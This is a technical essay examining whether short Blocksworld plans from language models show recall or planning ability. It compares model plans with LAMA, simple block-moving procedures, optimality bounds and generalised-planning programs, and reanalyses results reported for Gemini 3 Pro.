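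Lack of time seems to explain the results for large instances in the experiment by Göbel and colleagues. The anytime planner's plans were 39% to 56% shorter than lama-first's in the difficulty groups between 20 and 60, but only 14% to 23% shorter in the harder groups, as one would expect if the later searches had too little time.

Lack of time is a poor explanation for the long plans in group 10–20, though. Lama-first's plans there averaged 39.8 actions, and the anytime planner reduced this only to 37.6. The model's direct plans for the same ten instances averaged 27.4, so the anytime planner's were at least 37% longer than necessary. These are the second-easiest instances in the set, and on task 11-2 a similar series of searches had removed more than half of a 72-action plan in less time. The planner's log would show which searches ran and how long each plan was. An anytime planner produces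 several plans, so it would also be worth checking that the published figures refer to the last one.

### What a shorter plan proves

Suppose that a planner returns a valid plan of n actions and a model returns a valid plan of m actions for the same task, with m smaller than n. The shortest possible length, L\*, can't be greater than m. So

L\* ≤ m < n

and the planner's plan is at least n − m actions too long. This holds whatever the source of the shorter plan. A person, a lucky guess or a copied solution would prove it just as well.

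The comparison doesn't show how the model found its plan or whether that plan is close to optimal. If LAMA had stopped at its second plan for task 11-2, it would have returned 50 actions. A model's 48-action plan would have beaten it, despite being at least 41% longer than the shortest plan.

The length of any valid plan is an upper bound on the optimal length. This applies to the anytime planner's plans as well as lama-first's, although Göbel and colleagues describe lama-first as giving an upper bound on plausible plan lengths and the anytime planner as giving a "near-optimised lower bound". A lower bound requires an argument that no shorter plan exists, such as the count of blocks that have to move in the six-block case.

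This weakens the argument for recall, which relied on it being surprising that the model could beat a planner built to shorten its plans. In group 10–20, the planner's plans had on average at least ten unnecessary actions, so beating them may have required far less than either optimal planning or a memory of optimal plans.

### The competition's quality score

In the International Planning Competition's satisficing track, a plan of cost c scores c\*/c, where c\* is the cost of the best known plan. An unsolved task scores 0, and a planner's total score is the sum over all tasks. The following made-up example compares a model and a planner on four tasks.

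| Task | Best known length | Model's plan | Planner's plan | Model's score | Planner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 25 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 40 | 44 | 48 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 80 | none | 100 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Total score | | | | 2.91 | 3.27 |

The co-solved set contains the first three tasks. On these, the model's plans average about 24.7 actions and the planner's about 28.3, so the model ranks first. The planner ranks first on the total score because it also solved the fourth task. Both rankings are correct, because the co-solved mean compares plan length only on tasks that both solved, while the total score also rewards solving more tasks.

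In the real experiment, the model's direct approach solved 65 instances, so it could score at most 65. The anytime planner solved 87 and would have scored higher if its plans averaged more than 0.75 points each, which is the score for a plan about a third too long.

The two measures can rank systems differently even when both systems solve every task. Suppose the best known plans for two tasks have 10 and 100 actions. One system returns plans of 10 and 120 actions, and the other returns plans of 14 and 105. The first has the higher score, 1.83 against 1.67, but the second has the lower mean length, 59.5 against 65. Long plans dominate the mean, whereas the score gives each task the same weight. This affects the published averages too. About half of the actions that the model's direct plans saved over the 49 co-solved instances came from the four instances in group 50–60.

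Scores also change as researchers find better plans. When Richter and Westphal recalculated LAMA's 2008 result using better plans from their own experiments, its total fell from 236 to 227, although its plans had not changed. In their Blocksworld tests, they had no outside reference plans, so a score of 33 out of 35 means LAMA was close to the best of the planners tested, all of which might have been some way from optimal.

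In *GenePlan*, Murray, Dervovic and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write Python programs, each for a single planning domain, and repeatedly kept the ones that produced the shortest plans on training tasks. Over eight domains, the programs had an average score of 0.91 and took about half a second per task. State-of-the-art planners scored 0.93 with a limit of 30 minutes. A program written for one domain can therefore find plans almost as short as those a general planner finds in a long search, and find them much faster.

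### Stronger references for plan length

A simple way to shorten a plan is to remove unnecessary actions after the planner has found it. Nakhost and Müller's action elimination goes through the plan from the start, trying to remove each action together with every later action whose conditions then fail. It keeps the shorter plan if it still reaches the goal. In the six-block case, one possible 14-action plan puts B on C, deals with F and D, takes B off, puts it on the table, and later puts it back on C. If the method removes the first "pick-up B", it must also remove three actions that depend on it: the early stacking of B on C, its removal from C and its return to the table. The remaining 10 actions still reach the goal and form an optimal plan.

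Action elimination can only delete actions. If the search had put B temporarily on D instead of on the table, the plan would later contain "unstack B from D". Deleting the early actions would leave B on the table, so the unstack action would fail and B would never reach C. Action elimination therefore can't remove anything from this version, although it's also four actions too long.

Siddiqui and Haslum's local improvement can deal with such cases. It treats a section of the plan as a small planning task and searches for a shorter way to get from the section's first state to its last. Applied to the first twelve actions of this plan, it could replace them with eight. Competition planners have used tools of this kind for years. *ArvandHerd* (2011), for example, combines LAMA and another planner with a plan-improvement system called Aras. A fair comparison would apply the same tool to the model's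 plans too, which would also show how many of each system's extra actions were redundant.

Another option is to use newer planners and longer time limits. Corrêa and colleagues gave each planner 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. They ran LAMA and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar from the Agile track and Scorpion Maidu from the Satisficing track. LAMA solved 204 of the 360 tasks, DecStar 227 and Scorpion Maidu 234. In Blocksworld the three were much closer, with 28, 26 and 29 of 45. These figures count solved tasks, so they don't show whether the newer planners' Blocksworld plans are shorter. Scorpion Maidu is still a natural choice for a length comparison, since it won a track that rewards low-cost plans.

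None of these references shows how far a plan is from optimal. For small instances, an optimal planner can find the shortest length, and Corrêa and colleagues note that classical planners still have a "decisive advantage" at this. An optimal planner that runs out of time can still provide a lower bound. While A\* with an admissible estimate is running, the lowest f among its waiting states is never more than the optimal cost. If the search stops when this value is 36, no plan can have fewer than 36 actions, and a 40-action plan is at most 11% too long. This bound would limit how far both the model's plan and the planner's could be from optimal, which comparing the two plans can't do.

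## Short plans from simple procedures

In Blocksworld, the number of blocks that have to move is a lower bound on plan length. The same number limits the length of plans from a very simple procedure. A system that follows such a procedure can therefore produce shorter plans than a general planner without storing plans or searching for shorter ones.

### Why a simple plan is at most twice too long

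A block is misplaced if the stack from that block down to the table conflicts with the goal. It can be misplaced even when it sits on the right block, because a block further down may have to move. Every block above a misplaced block is misplaced too, so the misplaced blocks in a tower are always at the top.

Suppose n blocks are misplaced. Each has to move at least once, because it either rests on the wrong thing or is in the way of something underneath. Each move takes two actions, so every valid plan has at least 2n actions.

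Now consider a procedure that puts all the misplaced blocks on the table and then builds the goal towers from the bottom up. No block moves more than once in either phase, so the plan has at most 4n actions. If L is the length of this plan and L\* is the optimal length, then

2n ≤ L\* ≤ L ≤ 4n ≤ 2L\*

The procedure's plan is therefore at most twice as long as an optimal one. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) proves the same bound for a slightly better procedure.

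The guarantee depends on leaving correctly placed blocks alone. If a tower of ten blocks is already correct and needs only one loose block on top, taking the tower apart and rebuilding it with the extra block would take 38 actions, while adding the block directly takes two.

In the six-block case where a greedy search led to a plan of at least 14 actions, this procedure finds an optimal plan of 10. It moves C and F to the table, then puts B on C, A on B and D on E.

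### Placing blocks directly

Gupta and Nau's procedure avoids some unnecessary moves to the table. Whenever a clear, misplaced block can go straight to its final position, the procedure moves it there. It puts a misplaced block on the table to make room only when no such move exists.

A new six-block instance shows the difference. A is on B, C is on D and E is on F, with B, D and F on the table. The goal is two towers, one with E on C on B and the other with A on F on D. Four blocks are misplaced (A, C, E and F), so every plan needs at least 8 actions.

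| Move | Everything to the table first | Direct rule, starting with C | Direct rule, starting with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to the table | C to the table | A to the table |
| 2 | C to the table | E to the table | C onto B |
| 3 | E to the table | F onto D | E onto C |
| 4 | C onto B | A onto F | F onto D |
| 5 | E onto C | C onto B | A onto F |
| 6 | F onto D | E onto C | |
| 7 | A onto F | | |
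| Actions | 14 | 12 | 10 |

At the start, no block can go straight to its final position. C belongs on B, but A is on B. A belongs on F once F is on D, but E is on F and C is on D. Gupta and Nau call this kind of mutual obstruction a deadlock. Some block has to make an extra trip to the table, so 8 actions aren't enough and the 10-action plan is optimal. The direct rule produces this plan only if it moves A first. Moving C first leaves A and E blocking each other, which adds another trip.

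Gupta and Nau prove that this is the only source of difficulty. If r is the smallest number of extra trips needed to clear all the deadlocks, the optimal length is 2(n + r) actions. When there are no deadlocks, the direct rule always gives an optimal plan. Sussman's anomaly, the best-known difficult case in Blocksworld, has no deadlocks. In it, C is on A and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A planner that achieves one of these goals and then the other has to undo its own work. The direct rule puts C on the table, B on C and A on B, in six actions.

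Deciding which blocks should make the extra trips can be very hard. Gupta and Nau give an instance with 13 blocks in which one block, j, is involved in three deadlocks. Putting j on the table clears all three, more than any other single move, but every plan that does so takes at least 16 moves, and the shortest plan takes 15. Three other blocks have to go to the table anyway, and moving them also frees j.

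Finding a shortest Blocksworld plan is NP-hard, even when the goal fixes the position of every block. Unless P = NP, no method can find shortest plans for all instances in time polynomial in the number of blocks. But a procedure of a few lines can find a fairly short plan, so a short plan is weak evidence of planning ability. Consistently optimal plans for large instances with many interlocking deadlocks would be much harder to explain by a simple rule.

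### How close the procedures come in practice

Typical plans are much closer to optimal than the worst case. The crudest procedure puts every block on the table and then builds the required stacks. In experiments by John Slaney and Sylvie Thiébaux, cited in *Planning by Rewriting* (Ambite and Knoblock, 2001), its plans were around 1.22 times as long as optimal ones for instances of up to about 100 blocks.

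In the experiment by Göbel and colleagues that started the debate about recall, the anytime planner LAMA produced plans at least 37% longer than necessary in group 10–20. The crude procedure's plans are on average 22% longer than necessary on random instances. If it performed the same way in that group, it would have produced shorter plans than LAMA.

A simple procedure would also have been far quicker. *Blocks World*, the web page of a project Slaney and Thiébaux began in 1994, lists a report subtitled "Ten Thousand Blocks in Under a Second". The page also offers a program that specialises in optimal Blocksworld plans and copes well with up to about 150 blocks. Slaney and Thiébaux conjectured that with enough blocks, even the simplest procedure may produce plans as short, on average, as optimal ones. This is plausible because when most blocks' destinations are buried under other blocks,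 an optimal plan also has to move many blocks to the table.

Small edits to a finished plan can remove much of the remaining excess. Ambite and Knoblock generated 350 random instances with 3 to 100 blocks, made a crude plan for each and improved it with two rewriting rules. The improved plans were slightly shorter than the estimated optimal length, which Ambite and Knoblock calculated by dividing the crude plans' average length by 1.22. IPP, a general planner, couldn't solve instances with more than 20 blocks within 1,000 seconds. Its plans for smaller instances contained many unnecessary actions, because IPP minimises the number of time steps and allows several actions in each step.

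Other general planners of that period also produced long Blocksworld plans. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2001) compares three planners on competition instances. HSP2's plans averaged 153% of the length of System-R's, so they were on average at least 53% longer than necessary. FF, the paper's own planner, did much better, with plans about 4% shorter than System-R's.

*Ordered Landmarks in Planning* reports that an early version of FF produced plans averaging 77.2 actions on 20-block instances. Taking every tower apart and rebuilding it never takes more than 76. The same planner averaged 60 actions on those instances when guided by landmarks. These planners are more than twenty years old, and LAMA performs better.

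### One program for a whole domain

The Blocksworld procedures are generalised plans. A generalised plan is a function that takes any instance from a set, usually all the instances in one domain, and returns a plan that solves that instance. Researchers often write generalised plans as programs with loops and conditions.

*Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (Stein, Jain and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with Spanner, a domain in which a man walks down a one-way path from a shed to a gate, where he has to tighten loose nuts. Each spanner works only once, so the strategy is to pick up every spanner on the way and use a different one on each nut. A search can waste a lot of time here because a man who reaches the gate with too few spanners can't go back. In earlier tests, reported in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs Through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*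 (Stein, Hodel and colleagues, 2025), a greedy planner with 30 minutes per task solved 59% of the Spanner tasks. Python programs written by DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, solved all of them within 45 seconds each.

A program that solves every instance may still produce long plans, so GenePlan, the system by Murray and colleagues, selects programs that produce shorter ones. It gives GPT-4o several earlier programs with their average plan lengths or error messages, and prompts it to write a better program that combines their strengths. The table compares the final programs with LAMA and with programs GPT-4o wrote without this process. It uses the competition's quality score, calculated relative to the best plan found by any tested method.

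| Domain | GPT-4o's program without selection | GenePlan's program | LAMA, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavypack | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hiking | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Manyferry | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Manygripper | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Manymiconic | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Research | 0.11 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Trading | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Trapnewspapers | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

GenePlan's largest win over LAMA is in Trapnewspapers, a domain about delivering newspapers. LAMA's score is lower partly because it failed on 13% of the tasks, but it averaged only about 0.81 even on the ones it solved, so GenePlan's program, which runs in a tenth of a second, also found shorter plans than LAMA's long search.

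The opposite happens in the Research domain, where people read papers, run experiments and write up results, and advisers can speed up learning by teaching. GPT-4o's first program solved every task but scored only 0.11, meaning its plans were about nine times as long as the best ones. Measuring plan lengths and revising the program many times raised the score to 0.71 for the program finally selected, whose plans were still roughly 40% too long. A model that answers a single prompt has no such help, so it will produce short plans only if the first procedure it generates happens to be a good one, as the obvious procedures in Blocksworld are.

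### Where simple procedures work well and where they don't

Simple procedures give short plans when the parts of a task hardly affect each other, or when a detour adds few steps. In Blocksworld, the table always has room, so a badly timed move adds at most one extra trip per block. Bad moves also add few steps in Manygripper, where a robot carries balls, and Manyferry, where a ferry carries cars.

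Good procedures are harder to write when tasks share resources. Stein, Hodel and colleagues print part of a program for Logistics, a domain in which trucks and planes deliver packages. The program handles the packages one at a time. Suppose ten packages beside a truck all have to go to the same place in the same city. Delivering them separately takes 39 actions: three for the first package and four for each of the others, since the truck has to drive back every time. Loading all ten before leaving takes 21. Across the domains tested, the programs' plans were on average 1.1 times as long as the greedy planner's, so simple procedures don't generally beat planners on length.

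Small changes to Blocksworld can also make plans much longer. If the table has room for only a few blocks, Gupta and Nau's basic procedure shuffles blocks between two temporary stacks, which raises their upper limit for ten blocks from 20 moves to 130. They also describe a refinement that makes the limit grow much more slowly. If the blocks also differ in size and a large one can't rest on a small one, Blocksworld includes the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. With ten discs and three pegs, the shortest solution takes 1,023 moves.

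In some domains, a simple procedure may not find a plan at all. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing stones through a maze, a stone pushed into a corner can never be moved again. GenePlan generated a search algorithm for Sokoban that solved none of the tasks, while LAMA solved most of them. Helmert (2001) observes in *On the Complexity of Planning in Transportation Domains* that where finding an optimal plan is just as hard as finding any plan, there is no reason to settle for long ones. In Blocksworld, by contrast, any beginner can find a plan, and only the last few unnecessary moves are hard to remove.

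Short plans in Blocksworld are therefore weak evidence of recall. A test in a domain like Research would be more informative, because plans from an obvious procedure would be recognisable by their length.

### Programs with proofs, and where the procedures come from

Testing a program on a few hundred tasks can't show that it solves every task in the domain. Stein, Jain and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol write programs for 13 domains, including Blocksworld, in Lean, a language that can also check mathematical proofs. The model then had to prove that each program returns a valid plan for every permitted initial state and goal.

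The model wrote programs for all 13 domains and completed the proof for all but Transport, where the program still solved every test task. Blocksworld was one of the harder cases. The model couldn't write the proof in one piece, so it outlined it first and then filled in and repaired the steps. The program and proof together took about half an hour.

A program with such a proof can't be a store of memorised plans, because it works for infinitely many instances. It generalises over the whole domain, wherever the idea came from. However, the proof doesn't cover plan length. A Blocksworld program that took every tower apart would satisfy the theorem, as would one that followed the direct rule.

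The proof also does not show that the model invented the strategy. The researchers supplied strategies that language models had written in the earlier study, after checking them and correcting them where necessary. For Blocksworld, a model could also have learned a strategy from published text. Gupta and Nau (1992) set out the direct rule in seven numbered steps, and McCarthy (1987) had already written advice in plain English for rearranging towers.

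GenePlan provides some evidence that models can do more than repeat published strategies. Murray and colleagues invented the Research and Trading domains for their study, so GPT-4o couldn't have seen programs for either. It still wrote programs that solved every test task in both. But it relied heavily on the meanings of the names in the tasks. When the researchers replaced the names of actions, objects and facts with labels such as "action1", GenePlan failed on every task in all eight domains. Reading papers and trading goods are familiar activities, and GPT-4o may have adapted procedures from similar problems.

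Knowing a procedure is also different from being able to program it. GPT-4o had almost certainly seen descriptions of how to rearrange blocks, but when Stein, Hodel and colleagues tested it on Blocksworld, the programs it wrote with their main method solved only 6% of the tasks on average. DeepSeek-V3.2's programs solved all of the tasks in each of three runs.

A model that can write a correct program may not follow the same procedure when asked directly for a plan. The program keeps an exact record of where every block is, while a model writing a 100-action plan has to keep track of the blocks itself. Stein, Hodel and colleagues note that language models struggle with larger tasks when they write plans directly, although the programs they write can handle tasks of any size.

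The programs therefore show that a procedure is available to a model, but not that the model used it for a particular plan. The order of the moves can hint at which procedure the model used. On the six-block instance, a model that moved A, C and E to the table before building anything would probably be following the crude procedure. A 12-action plan that started with C would suggest the direct rule with an unlucky first choice. The 10-action plan would be less informative.

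## Plan length measured against a known optimum

Researchers can infer more about how a plan was produced from its length when they know the shortest possible length, because different methods add different numbers of unnecessary actions. Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind generated Blocksworld instances whose optimal plan length can be calculated with a formula. In April 2026 they reported that language models track this optimum with "near-perfect precision" where classical planners fail. They obtained this result with Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025.

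The description fits two of the four series of instances. In the other two, many of the model's valid plans contained unnecessary actions, and the number of those actions is good evidence of what the model was doing.

### Four series of instances

In the High Towers series, the task is to retrieve one block from 12 towers, whose height grows from about 8 blocks to nearly 1,000. Harvest has 4 to 207 towers of 5 to 8 blocks. Each tower contains one goal block, and the task is to stack all the goal blocks into a new tower. Interleaved Harvest has 2 to 100 towers with two goal blocks each. In the Grand Challenge, the number of towers, their height and the number of goal blocks grow together. The largest problem has 98 towers of more than 50 blocks, with 21 goal blocks in total.

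For k goal blocks, the formula for the optimal length is

L\* = 2(d₁ + … + d_k) + 2(k − 1)

where dᵢ is the number of blocks lying above goal block i. Each of those blocks goes to the table, which takes two actions. The lowest goal block stays where it is, and stacking each of the others takes two more actions. The smallest Grand Challenge instance asks for block b3 on block b16. Seven blocks lie on b3 and three on b16, so the formula gives 2 × 10 + 2 = 22, which matches the published figure.

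The formula doesn't match the High Towers results. It gives only even numbers, but every optimum listed for that series is odd, starting with 5, 21 and 69. A length of 2d + 1 would fit, and would be correct if the goal is for the hand to hold the block, since the last action is then a single unstack. The mismatch looks like an omission in the description rather than an error in the results, because LAMA also found plans of 5 and 21 actions.

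The plan-length formula for Interleaved Harvest is twice the number of blocks above the deeper goal block in each tower, plus two actions per tower. Plans this short are possible only if the upper goal blocks form the lower part of the new tower, so that the hand can stack each one as soon as it is uncovered. LAMA found plans of this length for 2 to 10 towers.

### How often the plans were optimal

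| Series | Instances | LAMA: valid | Gemini 3 Pro: valid | Gemini 3 Pro: optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Towers | 48 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| Harvest | 43 | 5 | 14 | 9 |
| Interleaved Harvest | 50 | 10 | 18 | 5 |
| Grand Challenge | 33 | 7 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 174 | 24 | 61 | 43 |

The model solved about a third of the instances, and 70% of its valid plans were optimal. Its best results were an optimal plan of 619 actions in High Towers and one of 766 actions in Harvest, with 104 goal blocks. But "near-perfect precision" applies only to the valid plans in High Towers and the Grand Challenge. The main text gives a success rate of about 58% for both Harvest series, whereas the detailed counts come to 33% and 36%.

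Bohnet and colleagues measure how far a valid plan is from optimal by its optimality gap, (L − L\*)/L\*, where L is the plan's length and L\* is the optimal length. A 110-action plan for a task with an optimum of 84 has a gap of 31%. The restriction to valid plans matters because many of the model's invalid answers have the optimal length. Of the 20 failed answers listed in the High Towers results, ten have exactly the optimal number of actions and nine have fewer, so those nine couldn't have been valid. Some of the nine are only one or two actions short, such as one with 703 actions where 705 are needed. Others break off early. In Harvest, the model gave a 16-action answer to an instance that needs 1,614 actions.

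A plan that has the right length but contains a mistake suggests that the model had a suitable method and made an error carrying it out. Naming one wrong block, for example, makes a plan invalid without changing its length. The model's plans go from optimal to invalid without first getting longer. Bohnet and colleagues attribute this to a strict limit on working memory or simulation, but occasional errors could also explain it. If the model made one error every 700 actions on average, about half of its 500-action plans would fail.

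Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline in *SokoBench*. They gave GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-oss 120B a version of Sokoban with a single box in a straight corridor, where there is only one sensible thing to do. Accuracy still fell steadily once the solution needed more than about 25 moves. They suggest that a small chance of miscounting at each step compounds over the length of the corridor.

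### What it took to beat LAMA

The model solved all 24 instances that LAMA solved, so this comparison avoids the selection problem in the experiment by Göbel and colleagues, where the set of instances solved by both systems left out many of the planner's solutions. The model's plans were shorter than LAMA's on nine instances, equally long on 13 and longer on two.

Simply putting every misplaced block on the table and then building the towers would have given shorter plans than LAMA on most of those nine. This procedure never takes more than twice the optimal number of actions. With 18 interleaved towers the optimum is 196 actions, so the procedure needs at most 392, while LAMA's plan had 576. With 20 towers, the limit is 476 and LAMA's plan had 614.

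A closer count extends this to the instances with 12, 14 and 16 interleaved towers, where LAMA's plans were less than twice the optimum. Only goal blocks can need a second trip, because all other blocks can stay on the table. N towers contain 2N goal blocks, and the lowest block of the new tower never needs a second trip, so second trips add at most 2N − 1 moves, or 4N − 2 actions. With 12 towers, the procedure's whole plan has at most 198 actions, compared with 260 in LAMA's. The same reasoning applies to two of the three Harvest instances on which the model beat LAMA. On the remaining two of the model's nine wins, the simple procedure might have produced a slightly longer plan than LAMA's.

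LAMA's failures on the other 150 instances are also less informative than they seem. The planners had 60 seconds per instance, whereas Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes. LAMA begins with a translation step that lists every concrete action, such as stacking b1 on b2. The third High Towers instance has about 600 blocks, so there are about 360,000 possible stack actions and as many unstack actions. Yet solving it only requires taking 34 blocks off one tower, which leaves little to search for. Richter and Westphal allowed up to five minutes for just one part of the translation, which finds facts that can't be true at the same time. Listing all the actions was also a problem in *MinePlanner* (2023), a set of planning tasks in large Minecraft worlds.

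If the 60 seconds included translation, size alone could explain many of the failures. LAMA's limit was between about 370 and 610 blocks in High Towers and between about 380 and 460 in the Grand Challenge, although the two series have very different goals. In Harvest it failed with fewer than 200 blocks, so the search is a more likely cause there.

A\* with LM-Cut did even worse. According to the text, it failed on every instance, but the detailed results list the smallest High Towers task as solved. A\* had to prove its plans optimal, whereas the model's plans were shown to be optimal afterwards, using the formula.

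### What the extra actions reveal

Interleaved Harvest is the most informative series because the model's valid plans there were often suboptimal. With 8 and 10 towers, LAMA found the optimum but the model didn't. With more towers, the model's plans were shorter than LAMA's but still much longer than the optimum.

Corrêa and colleagues often saw Gemini 3.1 Pro take every tower apart before building. Here, such a plan would have an expected length of 15N − 2 actions for N towers, if tower heights are spread evenly between five and eight. An average tower would then have 6.5 blocks, and taking off all but the bottom one would require 11 actions. Stacking the 2N goal blocks would require another 2(2N − 1) actions in total.

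| Towers | Optimum | LAMA | Gemini 3 Pro | Expected from taking everything apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 88 |
| 8 | 84 | 84 | 110 | 118 |
| 10 | 106 | 106 | 132 | 148 |
| 12 | 152 | 260 | 182 | 178 |
| 16 | 190 | 326 | 236 | 238 |
| 18 | 196 | 576 | 286 | 268 |
| 20 | 238 | 614 | 302 | 298 |
| 24 | 264 | none | 356 | 358 |
| 28 | 308 | none | 308 | 418 |
| 34 | 390 | none | 510 | 508 |
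| 72 | 788 | none | 788 | 1,078 |

The model produced 13 valid but non-optimal plans in this series. Ten are within 5% of the estimate, and all are within 11%, even though the estimate uses only the number of towers. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that the model falls back on "a less efficient clearing heuristic" when goals are interleaved. Judging by the plan lengths, this is probably the heuristic on which the estimate is based.

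The plan lengths don't quite prove this. A procedure that moves only misplaced blocks to the table would often give similar lengths, because the deeper goal block in each tower tends to be near the bottom. But that procedure can't explain the plan for 18 towers, which has 90 unnecessary actions, or 45 moves. The procedure adds at most 35 moves.

With 28 and 72 towers, the model produced plans of optimal length, far shorter than taking everything apart would require, so it must have stacked goal blocks directly as they came free. It seems to have used a crude procedure on some instances of the same kind of task and an efficient one on others, including larger ones.

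The Harvest plans show a similar pattern. Five were valid but not optimal. Three had 23, 46 and 49 unnecessary moves on instances where 28, 53 and 58 goal blocks had to move, a ratio of 82% to 87%. About 84% of goal blocks should start on top of another block, so these lengths fit a procedure that puts each goal block on the table as soon as it comes free and builds the tower afterwards. The fourth plan had 456 actions, compared with about 440 for taking everything apart. The fifth had one unnecessary move.

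The plan lengths cluster around those that a few simple procedures would give. If the model had been shortening its plans bit by bit, as an anytime planner does, we would expect the lengths to be scattered between the crude procedure's length and the optimum. Recalling memorised plans is not a realistic explanation for such large, newly generated instances, and it wouldn't produce this clustering anyway.

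The clustering doesn't show where the procedures came from. The model may have learned them from its training data or worked them out from the description. It may also have taken the efficient one from the prompt, which contains a solved example with four blocks. In that example, the hand puts the first block on the table because its destination is not ready, then moves the second straight to its final position, which demonstrates the whole efficient procedure. The prompt requires a correct plan but not a short one, so the model had no instruction to look for a better procedure than the first one that worked.

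### Step-by-step simulation or a spatial representation

Bohnet and colleagues consider two explanations for the model's success. The first is that the model uses its reasoning tokens to simulate the task step by step. Google's interface provides summaries of this reasoning. In the summary for the 22-action instance, the model finds the fact that b34 is on b3, traces the tower upwards and lists the seven blocks to remove. It does the same for b16, then writes out the moves and checks them. This text may not reflect the computation that produced the plan.

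The number of reasoning tokens supports this account. For successful plans, it rises linearly with the optimal length, at about 47 tokens per action. The ratio is the same across all the series, although the number of blocks differs greatly. The High Towers task with a 619-action plan has about 3,700 blocks, whereas the Harvest task with a 766-action plan has about 680. The model therefore seems to write out reasoning only for the blocks that have to move.

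We would expect a model that follows a procedure to use a constant number of tokens per action. Writing down an action such as "unstack b37 b14" takes around ten tokens, so 47 tokens would be enough to trace the block, draft the move and check it. If the model were searching through many alternative plans, its token use should rise much more steeply on harder instances. But we can't tell from the straight line whether the model learned the procedure in training or has just worked it out, because carrying it out would take the same number of tokens either way.

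Token counts also grow linearly on tasks that involve almost no planning. In Monti and colleagues' corridors, correct answers took about 30 to 51 more tokens per unit of length, depending on the model, though with a lot of scatter. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) found linear growth for GPT-5.2 on tasks such as finding the majority value in a list.

An older result also fits this interpretation. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* compared the number of reasoning tokens OpenAI's o1-preview (2024) used on Blocksworld instances with the number of states a search would have to expand to solve them. The token count didn't rise with the number of states. If a model applies a procedure, its effort should depend on the length of the plan rather than the number of states a search would expand.

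The second explanation is that the model forms a kind of internal map in which blocks from the same tower lie close together, and reads the route to a block from that map. Bohnet and colleagues raise this possibility because the facts about each tower are scattered through the prompt, and they wonder how the model finds the right ones without going through the whole list. This may need no special explanation, because language models of this kind compare each new token with all the earlier ones at once, so they can look up which block is on b34 without writing out a search.

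The idea of a map comes from Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. They trained small models on the connections in a fixed graph, a network of points with many separate paths leading out from a central point. The models learned to find the path to endpoints whose full paths they had never seen. Internally, the models represented points that are close in the graph as close together, even if those points never appeared side by side in training.

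Such a graph resembles Blocksworld, with the table as the centre and each tower as a path. However, those models had stored one graph in their weights over many rounds of training, whereas Gemini 3 Pro received each arrangement of blocks for the first time in its prompt. When earlier researchers put such graphs in the prompt, models trained to predict the next token failed to learn the task even for small graphs. Bohnet and colleagues acknowledge this difference and consider the step-by-step account much better supported. Testing for a map would require access to the model's internal activity.

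### The same tasks as graph operations

Bohnet and colleagues rewrote three of the series as graph tasks to find out whether the model relied on familiar words. The table became a "root", the hand a "transfer node" that can hold one item, and a clear block a "leaf". Unstacking became "DETACH_NODE". The rules and optimal plan lengths stayed the same.

| Series | Blocksworld version: valid (optimal) | Graph version: valid (optimal) |
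|---|---|---|
| High Towers, 48 instances | 13 (13) | 14 (14) |
| Harvest, 43 instances | 14 (9) | 13 (5) |
| Grand Challenge, 33 instances | 16 (16) | 14 (14) |

The model did about as well without the language of blocks and stacking, so its success can't depend much on those words. In the Grand Challenge, it solved eight instances only when they were presented as Blocksworld and six only when they were presented as graphs, including some of the hardest. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that the two versions may trigger partly different ways of reasoning. Chance is a simpler explanation, because the results include only one answer per instance and version. A model that makes occasional mistakes would also solve different instances if it answered the same prompts twice.

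The graph plans were not always optimal, although the main text describes them as staying strictly on the optimal line. In Harvest, eight of the 13 valid plans were longer than optimal. Most of these had exactly two extra actions, which amounts to one unnecessary move. The model may have moved the lowest goal block to the root before building on it, which the goal doesn't require.

Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model's performance is not "an artifact of memorization". The results on the graph version count against memorised plans and habits tied to particular words, but not against a memorised procedure. The new names are ordinary terms for working with tree-shaped data, a very common subject in programming, and the rule that only leaves can be detached shows that the blocks above a given block must be removed first. The prompt also includes the same solved example, translated into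 graph operations. A model could even recognise the original domain, as Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly did when Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string. The answer printed for the smallest graph task labels the nodes b2 and b49, as in the Blocksworld version, although the printed prompt calls them n2 and n49, which may just be an editing slip.

### Goals that don't get in each other's way

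The instances have a known optimum because their goals are easy to separate. In Harvest and the Grand Challenge, no tower contains more than one goal block, so the model can clear each goal block separately, which splits one very large problem into many small ones. Bohnet and colleagues attribute the model's success to this separation and leave more general arrangements of goals to future work.

A further limitation is that none of these instances contains a deadlock, the only thing that makes optimal Blocksworld plans hard to find. A deadlock requires at least one block that starts above another block named in the goal, which can't happen with one goal block per tower. Interleaved Harvest puts two goal blocks in the same tower, but the upper ones belong in the lower part of the new tower, so they can be placed first. In all three series, the optimal length is exactly twice the number of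 misplaced blocks, the minimum possible.

The direct rule that Gupta and Nau describe would therefore find an optimal plan for all of these instances, including those the model failed. High Towers doesn't even require that rule, because removing the blocks on top of the target is optimal. In *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, Slaney and Thiébaux showed that the running time of several near-optimal methods grows only in proportion to the number of blocks. More blocks make these tasks longer and create more chances for mistakes, but they don't make it harder to decide what to do.

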